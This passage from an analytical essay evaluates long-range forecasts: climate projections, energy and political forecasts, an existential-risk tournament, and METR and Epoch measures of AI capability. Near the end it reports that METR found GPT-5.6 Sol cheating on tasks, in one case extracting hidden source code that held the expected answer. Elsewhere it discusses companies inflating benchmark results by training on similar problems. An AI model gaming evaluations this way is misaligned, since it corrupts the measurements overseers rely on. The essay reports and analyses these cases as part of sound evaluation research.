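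On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven failures became successes, and one success, a 1970 projection by Mitchell, became a failure because it got the temperature about right but had too much warming per watt. Because the correction can count against a forecast as well as for it, it is more credible than one that could only turn failures into successes.

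Other models of the 1970s had a similar flaw. Their makers assumed that the air adjusts to new forcing at once, which exaggerates the warming because the ocean takes up heat slowly. They also counted only carbon dioxide, which understates the forcing, so the two errors roughly cancelled. Nic Lewis, commenting on a critique of the study, noted that total forcing has grown more than 50 percent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. A model that matches the observed temperature with so little forcing must warm more than 50 percent too much per watt of forcing. Most of these models still counted as consistent with observations because estimates of the real forcing are uncertain.

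That uncertainty makes the test lenient. Two projections, from 1977 and 1981, passed only on the corrected measure, although the forcings they assumed were already within the observed range, near its top. Part of the rise from 10 to 14 therefore probably comes from wider error ranges. Hausfather and colleagues also calculated skill scores, but they compared the projections with a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat when the world is warming. The IPCC, in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, later showed a selection of the projections both by time and by forcing.

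Lewis was commenting on a critical blog post by the economist Ross McKitrick (2020). McKitrick argued that temperature returns to a trend but forcing does not, and that fitting a line between two such series gives falsely precise results. When he used yearly changes instead, most of the intervals for the observed response included both zero and implausibly high values, and he concluded that the series were too short to measure the response.

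McKitrick's diagnosis depends on statistical tests that have little power with about 30 yearly values. Using yearly changes also discards most of the slow warming and keeps the year-to-year noise. He concedes that this "wipes out a lot of information". His intervals would have been wide even if the models were right. But he is right that passing one test on so short a record is weak evidence for a model.

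### When wrong inputs are a fair excuse

The US Energy Information Administration has published yearly projections of energy use and prices for decades. Lady (2010), in *Evaluating long term forecasts*, pointed out that the obvious way to find the source of a forecast's error is to rerun the original model with the inputs that actually occurred. But someone would have to keep the old software and a computer that can run it, possibly for decades, and generally nobody does.

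As a substitute, Lady proposed that analysts making a projection also run the model many times with its main assumptions changed, singly and in combination. They then use regression to find how each projected quantity depends on the assumptions. Years later, anyone can put the actual values into the regression and estimate what the model would have projected. Suppose analysts projected gas consumption of 100 units, the regression gives 92 with the actual inputs, and people used 88. Then 8 units of the error came from the assumptions and 4 from the model. Lady tried the method on the gas and electricity consumption of homes and businesses. It can correct only for assumptions the analysts thought to vary, so any error from an unforeseen change is counted as the model's.

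Lady's regression also avoids a weakness in Hausfather and colleagues' method, the assumption that warming is proportional to forcing. In 1988 James Hansen's group at NASA published projections from one climate model for three emissions scenarios, A, B and C. In Scenario C, forcing stops growing after 2000, but the modeled world continues to warm because the ocean responds slowly. Dividing that warming by the small growth in forcing overstates the response, and Scenario C failed the corrected test while A and B passed. Nobody can directly observe the response to a doubling of carbon dioxide, so Watson-Parris and colleagues instead compare modeled and observed warming since 1950.

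Whether to excuse wrong inputs depends on what someone wants to know. Hansen's group described Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three". By McKitrick's figures, it implied 0.28 °C of warming per decade from 1988 to 2017, while the world warmed by 0.20 °C per decade. Someone deciding in 2017 whether to trust the model's physics should correct for the errors in forcing. But a planner who had built for Scenario B in 1988 prepared for 40 percent too much warming. The uncorrected error is the right measure for that planner, whose costs were the same whichever part of the forecast was wrong.

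The excuse also weakens each time forecasters use it for an error in the same direction. McKitrick observed from a chart in Hausfather and colleagues' supplement that actual carbon dioxide levels have followed the bottom of the IPCC's projected ranges since the 1990s. Hausfather and colleagues argue that modelers can't be expected to predict human behavior, and that the scenarios were meant to span plausible futures. That is reasonable, but nobody gave the scenarios probabilities, so nobody can establish whether the ranges were badly calibrated, which was one of Muehlhauser's complaints.

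An input must also be independent of the outcome. Researchers tested Wright's law using actual solar installations, which were not independent of price because people installed more panels as prices fell. Correcting a forecast for actual installations therefore excuses too much of its error.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Political forecasts usually come from human judgment instead of a model, so there are no inputs to correct. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored probabilities that scholars and other highly educated forecasters gave in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

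Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues identified specialists based on how participants described their own work. They counted four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, plus nine border specialists.

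The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "Actual frequency" is a reference forecast that assigns every country a probability equal to the share of events that occurred over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
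| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Proliferation specialists clearly did better than non-specialists at 10 and 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72 percent to countries that tested a weapon within 25 years, compared with 52 percent from non-specialists. They had also given a lower average to countries that did not, 9 percent compared with 13, so they were not just predicting proliferation everywhere. Border specialists had no such advantage. They had given the border changes that occurred within 25 years an average probability of 37 percent, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41.

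Errors grew with the forecast horizon, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Some of this growth occurs because more events happen in 25 years than in five, which also makes a forecast of "no change" less accurate. Skill scores remove most of this effect by comparing forecasts with a baseline that predicts the actual frequency of events. Between the 10-year and 25-year horizons, the scores of proliferation specialists fell from about 0.67 to 0.50, and those of border specialists from about 0.36 to 0.12. At 25 years, the border specialists' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the baseline.

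Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation is easier to forecast because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while no comparable science explains why borders move. The proliferation specialists' advantage remained when the researchers counted as hard cases only the countries that had tested weapons, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In their main test of the specialists' advantage, Tetlock and colleagues compared 126 pairs of scores, but these came from 42 questions, each scored at three overlapping horizons, and many of the same countries appear in both years. All the nuclear events came from India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which did so in 2006. The study was also a side project. People spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps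 of 10 percent, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about slow-moving changes to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well, and they warn against sweeping conclusions.

### Does early accuracy identify the better forecaster?

If people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over 25, readers could use early scores to decide whose forecasts for 2050 to believe. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy seemed to decline more slowly for those who did better early on. But the early and late scores include some of the same events. Someone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a high probability of testing a weapon within five years had to give at least as high a probability for 10 and 25 years, and so got credit three times for one event. Of the five nuclear outcomes that count in the 25-year scores, four happened within ten years of the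 forecast. The exception was North Korea's test, as forecast by the 13 people who took part in 1988.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to 100. On these curves, proliferation specialists still do better after a century than if they had given every event a 50 percent chance, while border forecasters lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Extending three points to 100 years is itself a bold long-range forecast, and a constant 50 percent forecast is easy to beat when events are rare.

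Another limit is that a better record can depend on a single event, as it does with forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Their record also would not help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for the next 100 years, which were nearly the same, at 40 and 42 percent.

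Forecasts can be checked for consistency without knowing the outcomes. If the chance of an event in one period is f and stays constant, the chance of at least one in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Someone who gives a country a 20 percent chance of changing status in five years should then give it 36 percent in ten and 67 percent in 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was above zero raised their later forecasts by less than this. That could be a mistake, or they may have believed that the risk would fall. Tetlock and colleagues link consistency to accuracy, but the difference in consistency between specialists and non-specialists was not statistically significant.

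### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people to forecast both the near and the distant future, in some cases as far ahead as 2100. The questions covered threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). Some participants were experts on these subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in short-range forecasting contests. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group of experts or superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better.

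Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more pessimistic than the other group, especially about AI in the long run, and that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's mind. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think some participants were looking for evidence to confirm their views, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. But people could also sincerely expect AI to be safe for some years and dangerous later.

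By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the forecasts on those questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but their errors differed by subject. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for testing AI systems.

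| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The groups' equal overall scores may therefore reflect the mix of questions as much as equal skill.

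Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple reference forecasts, "no change" and an extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend. The institute notes that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which suits simple methods.

The institute then checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would hardly change the group's estimate. The result doesn't show whether short-range skill helps with long-range forecasting, because nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet.

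Chance could also have hidden a real relation between skill and long-range views. Suppose only 30 percent of the variation in short-range scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.3 × √0.3, or about 0.16. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

### What an early question must share with a distant one

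An early result is evidence about a distant outcome when the same cause drives both and continues to operate throughout the period between them. Temperatures since 2015 help forecast temperatures in 2050 because both depend on how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases. Hydrogen prices in 2024 have no such connection to whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, so an accurate forecast of those prices supports the same person's AI forecast only by showing general forecasting skill.

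Rival views of the distant future must also imply different probabilities for the early result. By Bayes' rule, someone who sees the result should multiply the odds of the distant outcome by

P(result if the distant outcome will happen) / P(result if it will not).

If the two probabilities are equal, the result is not evidence either way, however surprising it is. The four AI results in the table are easier to interpret as evidence about the two groups than about the distant future. Each was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the other group's. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But all four could come from the same unexpectedly fast progress in AI, in which case together they provide little more evidence than a single result.

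Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put it at 20 percent on average, and the other at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100. Neither group moved substantially toward the other during the study.

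Bayes' rule helps explain why such groups are hard to bring together. If both sides agree that some early result is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe, seeing it should raise the worried group's estimate from 20 to 50 percent and the skeptical group's from 0.12 to 0.48 percent. Both groups would have updated correctly, but they would be further apart in percentage points. To narrow the gap, they need an early test on which the two sides expect different outcomes, so that the result counts against one side's reasoning.

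Such questions are scarce, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, including judgments about which questions are most informative. This gives quick feedback and rewards people for understanding their opponents. But members of a group that shares a mistake can predict each other's judgments perfectly, so the method can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes.

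The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, as both groups expect, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). Since the tournament, the institute has also started a separate panel of experts on AI.

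## What does the record of AI capability consist of?

To forecast AI capability as a trend, researchers need a quantity they can measure repeatedly on the same scale. Whether Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists is a single yes-or-no outcome, with no earlier values to extrapolate. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known series of such measurements, which expresses AI systems' ability in hours of human work. The main alternative is an index from Epoch AI, a research institute, that combines the results of many AI benchmarks. Both series are statistical estimates whose values depend on the tasks and formulas used.

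### Ability in hours of human work

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the METR time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A time horizon of two hours therefore refers to the person's working time, not the system's. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

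METR starts with tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current suite has 228 tasks, grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid timing for 29 percent of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

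METR then runs an AI system on every task, typically six to eight times, and marks each run as a success or a failure. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four tasks.

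With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 98 percent chance of success on a one-minute task, 82 percent on a one-hour task and 30 percent on a 48-hour task. The chance falls to 80 percent for a task of about 70 minutes. A system with a 12-hour time horizon can therefore fail almost one in five hour-long tasks. Failures tend to recur on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third.

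Other kinds of work have very different time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, all growing quickly. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, as Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, pointed out in a note for METR (2026). A time horizon therefore describes an AI system's performance on a particular collection of tasks.

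### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The logistic formula has a similar assumption built in, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f, which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others but can never fall:

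log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t).

Each AI system has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all of them. In a second version, tasks that take humans the same time can also differ in difficulty, and repeated runs on one task can be correlated.

A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian tested it on tasks they had not used for fitting. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a model fitted to the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures built from proper scoring rules. Both versions did better on all 12 than the reference, a logistic curve with the same β for every system, which had done better than METR's published method on 11. The improvement came largely from AI systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance.

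The fitted function is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading AI systems crossed this flat range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour. The growth in time horizon over those two years probably overstates how much the systems improved.

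Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use release dates, so the formula does not produce the growth. They also found that their rescaled estimates of α match METR's published values almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore track overall ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

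That helps less with a forecast for 2030. Turning a forecast of ability into a task length requires knowing f for tasks of weeks or months, but the suite contains nothing longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond that point. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same improvement, whereas a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming.

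### Revisions and the 16-hour ceiling

METR has also revised its past values. In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the present 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, partly because some had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. The table shows how this changed the estimates, in minutes, for several AI systems.

| AI system | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
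|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones on the new suite. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite and 61 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI systems, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 keep their old values, so the trend since 2019 combines results from both suites.

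In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the time horizons of the strongest systems. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file from October 2026, gives a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate had risen by 11 percent and then fallen most of the way back.

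Alexander Barry explained the correction in a note for METR (2026) and tried other reasonable choices. These mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the closest to the end of the suite. If it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon would have been 9 hours instead of 12, because a few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower and push the 50 percent crossing further out. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public reduced the estimate to 7.2 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

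Human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that one person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in 80 percent of cases, and that an expert's estimate is within a factor of four. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest listed times are probably too long, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Barry's rough correction lowers the leading time horizons by about 30 percent, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published error ranges, which often extend a factor of two either way. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

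When an AI system succeeds at almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public system METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours that was so wide because no data remained for several long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference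 equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other systems, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one AI system, but it means that GPT-5.6 Sol's result cannot be used to test the trend.

Results from real work suggest that the suite makes AI systems look more capable than they are. With h = 11.3 hours and β = 0.6, the formula gives a 69 percent chance of success on a three-hour task. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the software that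 runs finished AI systems. The suite may overstate capability partly because companies train AI systems on problems a program can check, and METR's tasks are of this type.

METR changed its tests again in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful. The longer tasks raise the limit of what the tests can measure, but they also add another point where the record switches from one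 set of tests to another.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch deals with the ceiling by combining benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that recent benchmarks tend to saturate within one or two years, meaning that the best AI systems score so highly that further improvement no longer shows. A very hard benchmark has the opposite problem at first, because nearly every system scores close to zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through the AI systems that have taken more than one of them, using the formula

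score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

In this formula, C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose an old system scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark. A newer one scores 88 percent on it and 50 percent on a hard benchmark, and the newest scores 88 percent on the hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, each rise from 50 to 88 percent is worth 2 units, so the newest system is 4 units ahead of the oldest, although the two have no benchmark in common. If α is 2 for the hard benchmark, the same scores put the newest system only 3 units ahead. The accuracy of the scale's length therefore depends on how well the data determine α.

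Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 AI systems with 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. They did not use release dates in the fitting, yet the estimated capability of the leading systems rose roughly in a straight line over time.

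The method assumes that one number can describe an AI system's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but defend it as a useful simplification because it predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. But the errors have a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. If companies improve coding faster than other skills, the index will rise faster when it includes more coding benchmarks. Even splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's average score.

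Linking also assumes that a benchmark is equally difficult for every AI system. If later systems had trained on leaked questions, the index would overstate their capability. Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks because few systems have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are. The index is therefore least certain at the top of the scale, where any forecast starts.

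The two series agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues converted capability (C) into a time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. Capability correlated strongly with the logarithm of METR's values (R² = 0.85). But the comparison uses the same AI systems in both series, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be correlated. The correlation is therefore better evidence that both groups ranked the systems sensibly than that the trend will continue.

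### Why more AI systems are not more trials

METR's suite yields about a thousand or more runs for each AI system, but running the same task again usually adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs on a task were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent.

The tasks near a system's time horizon provide the most information about that horizon, and there are few of them. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the leading AI systems of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its result by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

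The record covers about seven years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, and its first four years include only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Of the 33 AI systems in METR's original series, 17 set a record when they appeared. The later ones are closely related. Of the 20 systems in Barry's analysis, 11 came from OpenAI, eight from Anthropic and one from Google, and many were successive versions of the same product.

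Record-setting systems are also a biased sample, because a system is more likely to set a record if METR happens to overestimate its time horizon. This bias grows as companies release more systems each year, which can make progress look slightly faster than it is. METR does not measure every release, and companies do not release every system they build. When METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, it estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, compared with an earlier published figure of 1.7. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's explanation that its estimate included unreleased systems.

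Errors in the shared tasks distort the growth rate less than they distort the individual values. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data treating the human times as uncertain and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Including people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But an error that grows with task length does change the growth rate. METR would have introduced such an error if it had used stronger professionals for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

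AI progress has only one history, and even perfect measurements of every AI system wouldn't provide another. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, comes from redrawing the tasks at random and refitting the trend. It shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had tested the same AI systems on other tasks, but not how much progress might have varied if researchers had made their main discoveries earlier or later.

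Those discoveries affect many AI systems at once. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Every system that set a record in Ho and colleagues' data from then until the study ended was a reasoning model. Ten such systems from three companies are ten measurements of the effect of a single switch to reasoning. Companies also build on earlier methods, so the effect of a discovery probably persists, as a shock does in a random walk with drift. Data on additional AI systems would help more if the shocks were temporary and each affected only one company.

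Suppose time horizons have doubled every seven months on average, or 1.7 times a year, and shocks that affect all AI systems typically add or remove one doubling in any given year. After seven years, the standard error of the average is 1/√7, or 0.38 doublings a year, so the 95 percent range for the underlying doubling time is about 5 to 12 months. Measuring a hundred more systems from the same seven years would barely change that range. Another seven years of data would narrow the range for doublings per year by about 30 percent.

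## How well have extrapolated AI trends predicted what came next?

METR published its first trend in March 2025, and the AI systems released since then provide a test of it. The trend's accuracy depends largely on how much of the record a forecaster chose to extend.

### Where the trend begins

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the same series, varying only the start date of the fit. The table shows them for the original tasks and the January 2026 suite, along with the two-year growth the newer figures imply.

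| Trend since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Two-year growth, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 300 times |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If time horizons grow 13-fold by February 2028, they would reach about a month of work, counting a month as 167 hours. They would reach three and a half months with 48-fold growth and nearly two years with 300-fold growth.

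Errors in the growth rate matter much more than errors in the starting level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If time horizons doubled every 218 days, they would reach one month 4.8 years later. Halving o1's starting value would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

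METR's error ranges don't account for the choice of start date. Its 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the estimates from fits to a longer period (196.5 days) and a shorter one (88.6 days).

Choosing a start date for a trend means predicting whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. A forecaster who starts in 2024 assumes that it will, while one who starts in 2019 assumes that growth will slow toward the average since 2019. As at Parkfield, choosing after seeing the data makes the fitted line look more certain than it is.

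### METR's 2025 forecast

Kwa and colleagues had a good reason to prefer the long record. They first measured nine systems released in 2023 and 2024, using tasks of a minute or more. The 2024 systems alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them to support an extrapolation. The researchers then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well, and found that the trend since 2023 extended back to these older systems, within the margin of error. Their final estimate was a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240.

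We can score this forecast starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on February 24, 2025 and has a time horizon of 60 minutes on the January 2026 suite. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The table extends five of the trends in Kwa and colleagues' paper from 60 minutes over those 346 days. An error of −1 means the forecast was half the measured value.

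| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for February 5, 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems since 2019 | 207 days | 3.2 hours | −1.9 |
| Systems since 2023, without the shortest tasks | 172 days | 4.0 hours | −1.6 |
| 2024 systems | 143 days | 5.4 hours | −1.2 |
| 2024 systems, without the shortest tasks | about 91 days | 14 hours | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 70 days | 31 hours | +1.4 |

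The main forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the faster trend from the 2024 systems by a factor of just over two. The three-month trend, which Kwa and colleagues had rejected as unreliable, came closest. That is weak evidence in its favor, because one of five trends spread between 70 and 207 days was likely to come close by luck. SWE-bench Verified, an AI benchmark of repairs to open-source software, gave the fastest trend. Kwa and colleagues had warned that this trend was probably too steep, because annotators had underestimated how long the easiest repairs take people.

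Measured in doublings, the main forecast has a skill of 0.47 against "no change", and the 143-day trend has 0.68. Neither is impressive, since any forecast with a doubling time longer than 48 days would have beaten "no change".

The forecast was also too low at earlier points. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, whereas a 207-day doubling time gives growth of 2.5 times. Kwa cautions in the same piece that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The misses are also related, because a gain that puts GPT-5 ahead of the trend in August will probably keep its successors ahead in November.

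METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The earlier trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 207 days, predicted 4.3 hours by then. Metavert gives the measurement's 95 percent interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. The measurement was at the limit of METR's task suite, so it can't show how far the forecast missed, but even the bottom of the interval is about twice the forecast.

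### How much one miss can prove

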